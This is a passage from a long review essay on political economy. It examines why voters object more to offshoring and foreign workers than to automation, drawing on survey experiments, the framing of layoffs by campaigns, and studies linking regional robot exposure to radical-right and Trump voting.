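The early draft tried to test the role of group identity. It combined seven waves of the American National Election Studies, from 1996 to 2016, with county layoff records. The records did not give the causes of layoffs, so the researchers used each respondent's occupation to estimate whether offshoring or automation was the greater threat. White people in jobs that could move abroad were more distrustful of politicians where layoffs were common. White people in jobs that machines could do were less distrustful, and non-white people showed no difference between the two threats. The survey questions on distrust included whether officials are crooked or care about ordinary people. Such distrust can help a populist, but the questions do not measure hostility to foreigners.

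In the draft's experiment, white respondents rated offshoring's harm to white workers higher than other respondents did. Those who held this belief most strongly were the most likely to want a radical leader after reading about offshoring, but not after reading about automation. This fits the idea that people see offshoring as a contest between groups. But the researchers did not assign the beliefs at random, and people who already felt that white Americans were losing ground may have been drawn to such leaders anyway.

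The published version omits this analysis and reports that race, party and a vote for Trump made little difference to the demand for radical leaders. According to McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026), the researchers still plan to study how much people see offshoring as a threat from foreign workers.

Comparisons between foreign countries are also inconclusive. Americans were more willing to limit imports after reading about Cambodia than after reading about France, a difference that economic nationalism doesn't explain. In Spain, it made almost no difference whether the new workers were Portuguese or Chinese, which fits economic nationalism better than dislike of distant groups.

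So economic nationalism may be enough to explain much of the reaction to offshoring, while the reaction to migrants needs another explanation. Hostility to an out-group is one possibility, but the evidence on immigration also points to language, taxes and fairness. Dislike of foreigners alone doesn't easily explain why some Swiss preferred resident foreigners, who were more present in their lives, to commuters.

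### When the machines come from abroad

The spread of AI could test this explanation. An Italian translator may lose work to an American company's software, and an American worker may lose work to a Chinese robot. A foreigner gains in both cases, so voters should be more willing to block the machine. Chaudoin and Mangini predict that an influx of foreign technology could lead American nationalists to demand limits on automation in general, including machines made at home. They also expect people in countries that do not lead in technology to be more willing to regulate it, since they have no leading industry to protect.

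Experimental support for this explanation is slight so far. In the car-plant survey, making the machines foreign changed the mix of measures people wanted, but total agreement rose by only about 2 points, which could easily be chance. Making the workers foreign instead raised it by 9.5 points. People may care more about foreign workers than about foreign companies, but the difference between the two effects is not statistically significant. One of the pictures showed Alibaba, so respondents may have been reacting to China in particular.

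American policy has begun to treat foreign machines differently from domestic ones. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission banned foreign-made robots, according to Ars Technica's *Who wins and who loses after US bans foreign robots?* (2026). The ban covers Chinese humanoid robots and robots from any other country, including the newest robot vacuum cleaners. The agency cited national security and pointed to security flaws that researchers had found in Chinese robots. It did not present the ban as a way to save jobs, and companies can still replace workers with American robots.

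The ban fits economic nationalism better than the prediction that hostility to foreign machines would spread to domestic ones. It protects the country's position in an industry but does nothing for workers whose employers buy American machines. However, the ban is weak evidence about voters because a regulator imposed it on security grounds.

Countries that buy their AI abroad face a harder choice than the model implies. Italy may not make the leading AI systems, but Italian companies can use them to make goods more cheaply and export more. An Italian nationalist might therefore hesitate to restrict American AI for the same reason an American would. A national AI industry would satisfy the wish for self-sufficiency, but the translator would then lose work to Italian AI.

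Governments usually lose support when the economy does badly, but Ciobanu and van Spanje (2025), in *How voters respond to economic shocks from abroad*, argue that shocks from outside the country may have the opposite effect. If that holds for AI, voters might blame their government less when workers lose jobs to foreign software than when the software comes from a domestic company.

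## Are machines accepted because people value what technology brings?

The value people place on technology explains little of why they object less to machines than to foreign workers. Many want limits on machines when surveyed, and they react to a robot about as they would to a new employee from their own country.

In Wu's partisan experiment, people were reluctant to restrict technology, and Wu thinks this is because they like it too much. They may like the cheaper goods and better tools it brings, or see it as progress that a country must not miss. They may also believe that no government could stop it. Psychologists suggest another possible reason: losing a job to a machine hurts a worker's pride less than losing it to a person.

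### Liking technology and wanting limits on it

In the World Values Survey's 2011 interviews in the United States, most people agreed that science and technology make life easier and more comfortable, and only 6.9 percent thought more emphasis on developing technology would be bad. Workers who deal with new machines have often accepted them too. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen found that German workers and their unions were open to new technology because they feared that a firm without it would lose to its rivals and close. The sociologist Ruth Milkman found American car workers saw it as a necessary evil that kept their company in business. In Spain, *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) found that people on average thought new technology was good for their workplace, and few wanted to slow it down.

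Yet Americans have also backed strict limits on automation. In May 2017 the Pew Research Center asked them about a future in which robots and computers could do most of the jobs people do now. Smith and Anderson (2017), in *Automation in Everyday Life*, report that 85 percent of the 4,135 adults surveyed favored restricting machines to jobs that are dangerous or unhealthy for humans, including 47 percent who strongly favored it. Job Market Monitor's *Future of work in US* (2017) reports that a smaller majority, 58 percent, wanted a limit on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines.

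People can sincerely give both sets of answers because the questions are about different things. Someone who hears "technology" may think of phones and medicine, while Pew described machines taking over most work. The proposal that 85 percent supported also still allows machines to do dangerous jobs, the use that is easiest to like, and agreeing to it in a survey requires no sacrifice. People can also agree with a limit without caring much about it. The year before, hardly anyone in the big American election survey had named automation or technology as the country's most important problem.

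People are a little more forgiving when they have a particular company in mind. In 2022, Ladreit reused Pew's question, which made respondents choose between limits and the view that firms are justified in replacing people with robots if they get better work at lower cost. Among those who had read about layoffs with no stated cause, 35.7 percent sided with the firms. The share was 4.2 points higher among those who had read that the company was automating, though about three in five of them still chose limits.

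But the Spanish evidence points the other way. Some of the researchers who found little support for slowing technology also ran the layoff survey described earlier, in which nearly half of respondents would have stopped a company from replacing its staff with robots. Perhaps people object more to a company dismissing almost all its staff, as in that survey, than to new technology in general.

The prospect of more jobs isn't what people like about technology. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who read nothing about the subject before answering, 61 percent expected industrial robots to reduce employment, 66 percent expected AI to, and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels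 Near*, found similar pessimism among 5,147 American and German workers in 2019, well before ChatGPT. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and only about a tenth expected it to reduce unemployment.

### Do people think machines can't be stopped?

*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) notes that optimists and pessimists alike tend to present the effects of technology as inevitable, although these effects depend on how people design the technology and how organizations use it. In a 2016 poll, two thirds of Americans thought that machines would do much of today's human work within fifty years.

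People can expect a change without thinking that nobody can prevent it. The layoff experiments asked what governments should do, but not what they could do. The indirect evidence goes against the idea that people see machines as unstoppable. In the survey by Baccini and colleagues, respondents agreed more strongly that politicians should prevent layoffs caused by new technology than layoffs caused by bankruptcy. People who thought machines were unstoppable would have little reason to answer that way.

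They might still believe that a government can save one plant but cannot stop a technology from spreading. If one country restricts machines, its companies have to compete with foreign companies that use them, which is what the German workers feared. Tariffs and border controls are also familiar, while few people have seen a government limit the use of machines. Machines may then seem inevitable in a weaker sense, in that a country could refuse them but would suffer large economic losses. This explanation seems plausible, but it is hard to tell apart from the economic nationalism that makes voters protect an industry in which their country is ahead.

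### Hearing about the gains as well as the losses

In most experiments on automation, participants learn only about the damage. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, tested how people respond when they also learn about the gains. In March 2022 they surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Everyone read about a manufacturing firm introducing a new computer-based technology to raise productivity.

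One sixth of the respondents read a short article modeled on the garment-plant story, in which an employee predicted that up to 150 people would lose their jobs and the rest would have to accept lower wages. Another sixth read that production costs would fall, that prices might fall, and that some jobs would be lost and others created. The other two thirds took part in a conjoint experiment, in which each person saw four tables showing the firm's prices, jobs and wages before and after the change, with the figures varied at random.

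Respondents rated how far they agreed that the firm's decision was fair, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.23 among those who read only about the costs, 3.68 among those who read the vague account of costs and benefits, and 3.37 among those who saw numbers.

The researchers suspect that people who read the vague account imagined a better outcome than the tables showed. In the average table, the price fell by about 21 percent. The firm hired 67 more high-skilled workers and raised their pay by 38 percent, but it dismissed 100 of its 200 low-skilled workers and cut the pay of the rest by a quarter. With the American wages in the tables, the firm's total wage bill would rise by about half, while low-skilled workers as a group would receive over 60 percent less than before. Few respondents will have worked this out, but even a glance at such a table shows that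 low-skilled workers lose.

Price affected the fairness ratings more than anything else in the tables. The average rating was 3.52 when the price of the product halved and 3.19 when it stayed the same. Job losses and pay cuts lowered the ratings, but pay increases did not raise them. The ratings did not depend on whether the firm produced cars, planes, smartphones or vaccines.

People were fairly tolerant even when they saw little benefit. When the firm cut three quarters of its low-skilled jobs without lowering prices or creating high-skilled jobs, the average fairness rating was still 3.09, just on the fair side of neutral. These respondents had read that such a technology could lower prices and create skilled jobs, so some may have given the firm credit for that. Magistro and colleagues also asked whether people would have made the same decision as the firm's chief executive. Those who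 had read only about the costs averaged 3.42, somewhat higher than their fairness rating.

Knowing about the benefits didn't change what people wanted the government to do. Respondents rated eight policies, and the groups' ratings differed by at most 0.07 points on each, which is small enough to be due to chance.

| Policy | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Fund programs that teach workers new skills | 4.04 |
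| Expand social spending for laid-off workers | 3.66 |
| Admit fewer unskilled immigrants | 3.55 |
| Introduce a basic income | 3.54 |
| Tax companies that replace workers with machines | 3.51 |
| Pay to keep displaced workers and guarantee them jobs | 3.50 |
| Raise trade barriers | 3.27 |
| Admit fewer skilled immigrants | 3.02 |

*Agreement from 1 to 5 among respondents who read only about the costs of the new technology, from the estimates of Magistro and colleagues.*

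People who had just read about a machine taking jobs supported admitting fewer unskilled immigrants as much as they supported taxing the machine's owner. But every respondent read some version of the automation story, so they may already have held these opinions.

The experiment also had no version in which the firm moved the work abroad. Imports lower prices too, so cheaper goods can explain the gap between reactions to machines and to foreign workers only if people credit machines more than imports for those lower prices. The garment-plant survey can't show whether they do, because it didn't let respondents choose a limit on machines.

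In other studies, good news about technology also had a weak effect on policy views. Battiston and colleagues gave some respondents a fictitious political statement promising higher productivity and new jobs from AI and automation. It lowered the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 2.6 percentage points, while a statement warning of job losses and worse working conditions raised it by 6.7. Arntz and colleagues told one group about research that had found no overall job losses from robots. This reduced the group's worry about unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations but did not move its policy views in any one direction. People already optimistic about technology wanted less government action, people with neutral views wanted slightly more, and pessimists' views did not change.

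### When the story names who profits

People's policy views can change when they hear that someone is profiting unfairly at workers' expense. In *Automation and the future of work*, Jeffrey (2021) ran a preregistered survey experiment with 2,500 UK residents. When people felt more vulnerable to automation, their support for redistribution stayed the same or fell, but it rose when Jeffrey added rhetoric that led them to see the resulting inequality as unfair. The rhetoric blamed the rich for benefiting from automation at workers' expense, according to a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work. The effect was strongest among more educated people.

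In the four-country experiment, people's views of fairness shifted but their policy views did not. The contrast with Jeffrey's result may arise because participants rated one firm's decision, which a basic income or a training program would not reverse. Jeffrey's rhetoric was about the whole economy, and redistribution is an obvious remedy if the rich are taking too much.

Jeffrey's result also fits the idea that people don't blame machines because nobody in particular seems to gain from them. Once the rhetoric identified a group that gained, people wanted money moved from that group to the workers. The published summaries don't mention limits on machines, so it is unclear whether the same rhetoric would raise support for blocking automation.

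Without such rhetoric, naming automation as the cause does not make a layoff seem worse. When Ladreit asked how unfair it was for the workers to lose their jobs, the answers were practically identical whether the article named automation or gave no cause. Personal experience may make some people more sensitive. Jeffrey and Matakos (2024), in *Automation anxiety, fairness perceptions, and redistribution*, told people that automation could disrupt work in ways they might consider unfair. Beliefs about fairness, combined with exposure to job losses during the COVID-19 pandemic, raised support for redistribution. Ladreit found no similar pattern among people who had ever been unemployed, but a layoff long ago is probably less vivid than one during the pandemic.

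### One's own job and a stranger's

In 11 studies published in 2019, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni asked more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America how they felt about workers being replaced by robots or by other people. In the basic experiment, participants read about a company that needed to cut costs and could replace its staff with either new employees or robots. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) explains that the researchers randomly assigned some participants to judge the case as outsiders and others to imagine that they were about to lose their own job.

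In *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds 2019), 67 percent of the outsiders preferred that the jobs go to other people, compared with only 40 percent of those who imagined their own job at stake. Participants reported more sadness, anger and frustration when robots replaced other people than when new employees did, but less when robots replaced the participants themselves.

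The researchers' explanation is that people compare themselves with other people far more than with machines, so someone who loses a job to a new colleague may conclude that the colleague is better. Participants rated replacement by a robot as less of a threat to their identity. They also felt less threatened by a human replacement who relied on AI, according to *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), a statement from the Technical University of Munich, where two of the researchers worked. This second finding is useful evidence for the explanation because the rival was still a person and only the source of the rival's ability had changed.

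The same participants who found being replaced by a robot easier to bear at first also thought machines more dangerous to their future at work. Puntoni told the Rotterdam School of Management (2019) that a worker can hope to catch up with a better colleague, but the gap between a person and a robot may be permanent. TUM reports the same effects among people who had recently lost their jobs, so they don't occur only when people imagine a layoff.

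Outsiders' reactions matter most for explaining how voters react, because when a plant dismisses 900 people and the story makes national news, nearly everyone who hears it is judging someone else's layoff. In this research, outsiders minded replacement by robots more than replacement by other people. Self-worth therefore can't explain why the public at large is lenient toward machines. If the outsiders' preference carried over to policy, voters would be harder on machines than on people.

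It could explain why the affected workers protest less. Fuchs said it was conceivable that employees' representatives respond less strongly to job losses from automation than to those from outsourcing, but the team suggested this as a topic for future research. The basic scenario did not mention where the new employees came from. A worker might find it more humiliating to lose a job to a low-paid foreigner, or might blame the low wage and feel no worse about their own abilities.

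People also tend to think automation won't affect them, even when their own jobs are at some risk. In the 2016 poll, four fifths of Americans thought their own kind of job would still exist in fifty years. About a quarter of the workers surveyed by Arntz and colleagues worried they would lose their own job within five years, while twice as many expected unemployment to rise. But this belief can't explain the different reactions to migrants and machines either, since most people who object to immigration aren't worried about their own jobs.

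### Robots and workers from the same country

The benefits of technology don't seem to explain much of why people accept machines. If they did, people would mind a machine much less than a new worker from their own country, who brings no new technology. But in both the Spanish survey and the car-plant experiment, people reacted about as strongly to machines as to these workers.

Perceived benefits fit the results better than inevitability or self-image, but they explain why people generally tolerate machines better than why people treat machines and foreigners differently. They account for the price effect in the four-country experiment and for the public's goodwill toward technology, which probably helps keep demands for limits off the agenda. The inevitability explanation is mostly untested, and people's willingness to have politicians prevent automation layoffs counts against it. Self-image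 matters to the worker who loses the job, but for everyone else the effect is the opposite of what the self-image explanation predicts.

Goodwill toward technology could still make people more accepting of machines in a way that the Spanish and American comparisons hide. Two thirds of the outsiders in Granulo's study preferred a human replacement, yet Spaniards were no more eager to stop the robots than to stop the new workers. People may dislike seeing a robot take someone's job but also accept that companies must modernize, and the two feelings may roughly cancel out. In that case, people accept machines partly because of the benefits they expect, and a company that automated without lowering its prices would lose some of that goodwill.

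## How much of the difference comes from politicians and the media?

Politicians and the media can change whom voters blame for a layoff, but they probably explain only part of why voters object more to foreign competition than to machines. Candidates and journalists have talked about trade far more than about automation, so voters may blame what they hear others blame. In one experiment, a short news story shifted blame by more than 20 points but changed views on policy much less. In another, people reacted more strongly to offshoring than to automation even though no politician had told them whom to blame.

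### The demand for populism and its supply

In *Why Does Globalization Fuel Populism?*, Rodrik (2020), one of the two economists behind the garment-plant survey, separates voters' demand for populism from politicians' supply of it. Populism here means politics that claims to defend ordinary people against an elite. On the demand side, someone who loses work to imports may want a politician who promises tariffs, or may feel insecure and draw a sharper line between "us" and outsiders. On the supply side, when many voters are in distress, parties may offer more radical economic programs or stir up conflicts over identity so that voters think less about economics.

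In the invented town, the forty replaced workers lose the same income whatever the cause, and that loss makes people want an explanation. A candidate who visits and blames a trade agreement offers one, which might persuade people even if machines now do the work.

Politicians can explain economic distress in different ways. The American populists of the 1890s spoke for indebted farmers and blamed bankers and the gold standard. They opposed tariffs, which they saw as a tax on ordinary people. Many campaigners for Brexit wanted less immigration but, at least officially, freer trade. Rodrik, in *Populism and the economics of globalization*, argues that history and economic theory made some backlash against globalization predictable, but not the form it took. Still, voters' interests limit politicians' choice of explanation. Cotton and wheat farmers sold much of their crop abroad, so opposing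 tariffs suited them.

Rodrik thinks globalization provokes such a large reaction because it offers obvious outsiders to blame, such as foreign exporters, migrants and international banks. By 2020 researchers had found consistent evidence for the demand side of this account, which concerns voters, but much less for the supply side, which concerns politicians. Almost no systematic work had tested whether parties stir up identity conflicts to distract voters from economics. Such attempts do not always succeed. The political scientist Daniel Hopkins found that Trump's 2016 campaign had strong anti-Latino undertones, but that prejudice against Latinos did not strongly predict who moved to Trump.

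### Who talks about machines

Only three of the 3,650 answers in the 2016 election survey mentioned earlier named automation or technology as the country's main problem, and voters had heard little about either from the candidates. Hillary Clinton was the only major contender who acknowledged automation as a challenge, and her campaign website mentioned it six times in the whole election cycle. Trump's senior advisers denied that it had much to do with the decline of manufacturing.

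The imbalance continued after the election. By April 2020, Trump had used "automation," "robot" or "technology" in 29 tweets and "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528, or at least 18 times as many, according to Chaudoin and Mangini. The comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because many of the trade tweets were probably announcements about tariffs he was imposing or agreements he was negotiating as president, not explanations of job losses.

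News coverage of trade also leans negative. The political scientist Alexandra Guisinger analyzed more than 40 years of it and found that bad news produced almost 40 percent more stories than good news. A single closure can also get attention out of proportion to its size. In late 2018 General Motors announced plant closures that it expected to eliminate 3,805 American jobs. Private employers in the United States cut 6.9 million jobs that quarter and created 7.7 million. Yet Trump attacked the company for months. An Ohio senator blamed Trump's trade negotiations, industry experts blamed his tariffs, and the company's chief executive cited changing market conditions.

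These counts can't show whether voters ignored automation because politicians did, or politicians ignored it because voters had no interest.

### What candidates say in places with robots

Campaign speeches offer a better test, because the same candidate speaks in many places. For *Commerce and Campaigns*, Flaherty, Trinh and colleagues (2026) collected 1,922 speeches from the American presidential campaigns of 2008 to 2024. They identified where 1,406 of them were given and used a statistical model to estimate how much of each speech was about trade.

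Their theory assumes that voters can see their local economy doing badly but don't know whether trade is the reason. The tariff level that people in a region believe would suit them is

τ̂ = Ψτ + (1 − Ψ)τ₀

where τ₀ is what they believed before the campaign, τ is the level that local conditions point to, and Ψ, between 0 and 1, rises as candidates talk about trade there. Suppose that on a scale from 0 (free trade) to 1 (high tariffs), a declining factory town has a τ of 0.8, and its residents start at 0.4. If speeches raise Ψ from 0 to 0.25, the residents move to 0.5.

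In the model, τ depends on the shock but not on its source, so a town that lost jobs to robots also has a high τ. Candidates only have to make the link to trade sound plausible. Flaherty and colleagues acknowledge that speeches making this link could mislead people about why their town declined.

A speech about trade also leads voters across the country to give the issue more weight, wherever the candidate gives it. This is dangerous for the party in power, which won the last election with votes from both regions that gain from trade and regions that lose from it. Praising exports in a farm state may win votes there but lose votes in Michigan. Challengers want to break up that coalition, so the model predicts that they will talk about trade and that incumbents will keep quiet.

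Candidates behaved much as predicted. Challengers devoted more of their speeches to trade in places that specialized more in manufacturing or were more exposed to Chinese imports or industrial robots. For a one standard deviation increase in each measure, the share of a speech about trade was higher by 0.15 standard deviations for manufacturing, 0.12 for Chinese imports and 0.26 for robots. Candidates of the party in power rarely adjusted their speeches in this way. Leaving out any one candidate, including Trump, did not change the results.

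Challengers talked more about trade in places that robots had affected, as one would expect if politicians helped direct anger about machines toward foreigners. However, American robots are concentrated in the car industry, which also faces foreign competition. The threat of imports may be one reason the factories automated, so blaming trade in Detroit is not entirely wrong.

Candidates did not talk more about immigration in these places, and in areas with many factories or robots they often talked about it less. Flaherty and colleagues take this as evidence that candidates were responding to economic interests rather than exploiting fear of foreigners. The finding weakens the idea that politicians turn anger about lost factory jobs against migrants in particular. But a speech about trade can also encourage resentment of foreigners, and a candidate who attacks immigration in Arizona can reach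 Michigan voters on television. The researchers also measured only what candidates said, not whether listeners changed their minds.

### One closure, several culprits

Brutger and Guisinger, in *Framing Layoffs*, tested how the explanation of a closure affects the public. In the summer of 2020 they surveyed almost 6,000 Americans and Canadians. Everyone read that General Motors would close several plants, with at least 1,500 people losing their jobs at each. A control group read nothing more, and four other groups each read one explanation that the researchers had based on real coverage:

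- Buyers were abandoning traditional cars, and the company was investing in electric and self-driving ones.
- New American tariffs on steel and aluminum had raised the company's costs.
- Lower tariffs under trade agreements had let in more foreign cars.
- The pandemic had reduced sales.

Respondents then chose between three reasons for the closures: government policies had failed, General Motors' management had failed, or something else.

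| Explanation in the story | Blame government | Blame General Motors | Blame something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 32 | 41 | 27 |
| Higher tariffs raised costs | 59 | 23 | 18 |
| Lower tariffs let in foreign cars | 48 | 34 | 18 |
| Pandemic | about 32 | 29 | about 39 |

*Percentage of respondents choosing each answer, calculated from the control-group shares and effects that Brutger and Guisinger report.*

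Both tariff stories turned people against the government, although the policies blamed in them were opposites. Even the pandemic story reduced blame of General Motors by 12 points, so having an external cause to cite helped the company. The story about changing markets also seemed to help, but that effect could be due to chance.

The large shifts in blame may partly show that people understood what they read. Someone who has just learned that tariffs raised a company's costs can choose "government policies failed" without changing any opinion. Views on policy, which are a harder test, moved much less. The story that blamed low tariffs reduced support for lowering trade barriers by about 3 percent, and the story that blamed high tariffs raised it by about 5 percent. Neither the market story nor the pandemic story changed views on trade.

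None of the stories changed how much people favored wage support or retraining. This matches the layoff experiments described earlier, in which the cause of the layoffs affected what people wanted to block much more than whom they wanted to help.

Brutger and Guisinger suggest that hearing the same explanation many times may have a larger effect than reading one article. That is plausible, especially if nobody argues against it. Earlier experiments cited by Flaherty and colleagues found that persuasion weakens or disappears when people hear both sides, and on trade people often hear only one, because incumbents avoid the subject. But the 37 percent of respondents who had followed the General Motors story in the news generally reacted less to the explanations. The difference was mostly too small to rule out chance, but it suggests that people who already have an explanation are harder to persuade.

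The study did not include a story in which robots replaced the workers. The market story came closest because it described new kinds of car, but it did not explain how the company would build them.

### Candidates who promise protection from machines

If voters overlook machines only because politicians do, a candidate who promised to protect workers from machines should be as popular as one who promised to protect them from foreign competition. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, tested this in ten countries. Each respondent read excerpts from a candidate's speech that promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changing consumer demand. Some candidates only made the promise, others added populist rhetoric, and others combined it with ethno-nationalist rhetoric, which defines the nation by ancestry and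 culture and treats outsiders as a threat.

Support for protecting workers was lower when the threat was technology than when it was one of the other threats. This counts against the idea that politicians alone explain the difference, because here the candidates gave machines the same attention as the other threats and used the same kinds of rhetoric. People also wanted more protection from changing consumer demand than from machines, which suggests that foreigners are not the whole explanation either, since changing demand benefits no foreigner in particular.

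However, every kind of speech appealed to workers who felt vulnerable to technology, so they evidently did not need a candidate who blamed foreigners. Politicians may therefore have neglected a receptive audience, although it may have been too small to win them an election.

Telling people about the threat without offering them a culprit seems to win candidates little support. In US survey experiments, Heinrich and Witko (2022, *Technology Threats to Employment, Issues, and Candidate and Party Preferences*) told a random subset of respondents their own risk of losing their job to technology. Respondents then evaluated hypothetical candidates who prioritized different issues, with party labels in one version and without them in another. Learning their risk did not move people toward candidates who put the economy, unemployment or welfare programs first, although it should have if fear of machines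 creates demand for economic help.

When candidates had party labels, people in jobs highly exposed to automation differed somewhat from others in how much they rewarded candidates for particular priorities, but learning about the risk did not explain the difference. Learning about it did make Republicans, and independents in less exposed jobs, slightly more supportive of Republican candidates. The reason is unclear, because Democrats have the stronger reputation for helping the unemployed. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Technology threats to employment, issues and candidate and party preferences*, Democrats gained little support from that reputation among the people most exposed to automation.

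These null results fit two explanations. Voters may need a politician to tell them what a threat means before it affects their vote, and politicians may not have done this for technology. Or most voters may not care enough about technology for it to outweigh party loyalty. In Jeffrey's British experiment, people wanted more redistribution after hearing that the rich were profiting at workers' expense. This favors the first explanation, though the experiment measured policy views rather than votes.

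### What kind of leader people want

The survey by Baccini and colleagues helps show how people react when no politician has just told them whom to blame. Respondents learned from a single phrase whether offshoring, new technology or bankruptcy had caused the 1,000 layoffs. The survey ran from December 2021 to January 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

After saying to what extent politicians should prevent the layoffs, people rated from 0 to 10 how good five kinds of leader would be at preventing them. Two of these, a politician who listens to the people and a political outsider, were typical of populists. The other three, which the researchers call authoritarian, were the leaders described earlier: one who ignores rules, one who uses force, and one who puts their own constituents first.

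The cause of the layoffs had no clear effect on demand for populist leaders. Offshoring and technology each raised these leaders' ratings by less than 0.1 points compared with bankruptcy, and both increases could easily be chance. One reason may be that people already rated such leaders highly. After the bankruptcy story, a politician who listens to the people scored 7.7.

Authoritarian leaders did gain support after the offshoring story, with an average rating of 5.23 compared with 5.01 after the bankruptcy story. The difference is small but remains statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. It came mainly from greater approval of leaders who would use force or favor their own constituents.

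The survey gave no politician's account of the layoffs, so the stronger reaction to offshoring seems to come from voters themselves. But respondents had already heard plenty of such accounts. Trump had threatened companies such as Carrier, Toyota and Harley-Davidson with unspecified "consequences" if they moved production abroad. People who wanted a forceful leader after reading about offshoring may have remembered this, whereas no comparably prominent politician had threatened a company for buying robots. However, if respondents were only repeating Trump, his voters should have reacted more strongly than others, and the study found little sign of that.

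### Do politicians lead voters or follow them?

Politicians may blame foreigners because they have learned that it works. Chaudoin and Mangini describe politics as a competitive market in which opportunists look for grievances that will rally supporters. In their account, politicians and the media amplify a message that voters are ready to hear, and messages about machines do worse partly because nationalists disagree about whether to limit automation.

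Andrew Yang, Bernie Sanders and Bill de Blasio in the United States, Jeremy Corbyn in Britain and Benoît Hamon in France all proposed some form of tax on robots, and none of them won the office they sought. This is only weak evidence that voters don't want such a tax, because the candidates lost for many reasons and few of them made it central to their campaigns.

Parties also respond to grievances that voters already have. In 2015 a sudden rise in the Swiss franc hurt Poles with mortgages in that currency. Before that year's election, the right-wing party Law and Justice added proposals to make banks bear more of the cost, and borrowers who had previously voted for the government became more likely to switch to Law and Justice.

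Other evidence suggests that politicians shape voters' views as well as follow them. A factory town's economic interests do not depend on which party holds the White House, but in the campaign speeches, mainly the challengers talked about trade there. What voters hear therefore depends partly on what suits a candidate. In 2016, strong Republicans were more hostile to trade agreements than Democrats were, which was contrary to their party's long-standing position but matched their candidate's.

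That reversal could have happened because Republicans adopted Trump's views or because people who already disliked trade moved to Trump. Rodrik found some sign of the second in the 2016 election survey. The 154 respondents who had voted for Barack Obama in 2012 and then for Trump were more hostile to trade agreements and immigration than other Obama voters. But the interviews took place shortly before and after the election, when some of the switchers may already have chosen Trump and adopted his views.

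Interviewing the same people before and after a party changes its message would help separate the effect of party messages from that of voters' existing views. If voters change their minds about trade only after their party does, the messages matter more. If they already held the view and then change parties, their existing views matter more. Researchers could also compare opinion in factory towns where a challenger visited and talked about trade with opinion in similar towns that only the incumbent's side visited.

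Canada was a promising place to study what happens when a party takes up automation. Before an election there, the Public Policy Forum, a think tank, reported that people who feared losing their jobs tended to hold populist and nativist views. But that fear was not linked to how people intended to vote or to which party they thought would manage technological change best. If one party had then campaigned on automation and fearful voters had moved toward it, that would have suggested that fear had been unrelated to voting earlier because the parties weren't talking about the issue.

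Comparing countries could also help, because politicians have blamed foreigners more in some countries than in others. Baccini and colleagues plan to study whether Europeans or Canadians react as Americans did, according to McGill University.

An experiment could also give respondents as clear a culprit for automation as they have for offshoring. Some would hear a candidate blame a named company that profits from replacing workers with software, and others would hear the same candidate blame a foreign manufacturer in equally strong terms. Repeating the messages over several weeks would be closer to a real campaign than showing one article. If respondents then wanted to restrict machines as much as imports, much of the usual gap would be due to what politicians choose to talk about. If the gap remained, it would be due mostly to voters themselves, though they would already have heard politicians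 blame trade for years.

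## How do people who lose out to machines vote?

In places where robots took over more work, more voters supported Donald Trump or Europe's radical right, meaning parties such as the Sweden Democrats that combine nationalism with hostility to immigration. In the United States, fewer people in those places voted. Chinese imports also moved votes to the right, but they did not lower American turnout.

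### Measuring a region's exposure

Ballots are secret, so researchers can't look up how a worker replaced by a robot voted. Most of them compare places instead. The International Federation of Robotics counts robots by country and industry but not by town, so researchers estimate how many reached each region from the industries it already had:

E_r = Σ_i s_ri × (ΔR_i / L_i)

Here s_ri is the share of region r's workers who were in industry i at the start, ΔR_i is the number of robots the industry added nationwide, and L_i is the industry's workforce in thousands. For imports, ΔR_i is the growth, in dollars, of imports from China.

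Suppose carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers, food factories add 2, and other industries add none. In one region, 10 percent of workers make cars and 5 percent process food, so its exposure is 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 2, or 2.1 robots per thousand workers. In another region, 1 percent make cars and 15 percent process food, so its exposure is 0.5. Researchers then check whether votes changed more in the first region.

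A difference in votes might still have another cause. Firms install more robots when business is good, and voters may be more likely to support mainstream parties in good times, which would hide a shift to the radical right. Or a state may weaken its unions, which gives firms less reason to automate and may also make workers less politically active.

To get around this, most studies use robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, which is something that affects how many robots a region gets but should not affect its votes in any other way. Suppose foreign adoption predicts one more robot per thousand workers in the car region than in the food region, the car region actually gets 0.8 more, and a party gains 1.2 points more there. The estimated effect is 1.2 / 0.8, or 1.5 points for each additional robot per thousand workers. The method fails if something else hit car regions in every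 country at the same time.

### Robots and the right

In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. The radical right's share of the vote was 1.8 percentage points higher where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher. That difference is nearly a third of the radical right's average share of 5.7 percent.

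Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2016 with Mitt Romney's in 2012 across more than 3,000 American counties. Trump's share was 5.9 points higher on average, and the gain was 1.3 points larger for each extra robot per thousand workers. In the example above, Trump would gain about 2 points more in the car region than in the food region.

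| Outcome | Simple comparison | With an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Radical right's share of the vote in Western Europe | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trump's gain over Romney | +0.4 | +1.0 |

*Effect of one standard deviation more exposure to robots, in percentage points, calculated from the estimates of Anelli and colleagues and of Frey and colleagues.*

The instrument more than doubles both estimates, so they depend heavily on whether it is valid. It is less convincing in the American study. The preferred version uses each area's industries in 1980 but still relies on American robot adoption, so other changes that affected the whole American car industry could have influenced the result. When the researchers used European adoption instead, it predicted American exposure poorly in the most demanding analysis. The estimate in that analysis rose to 6.8 points per robot, but it was so uncertain that the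 true effect could be zero.

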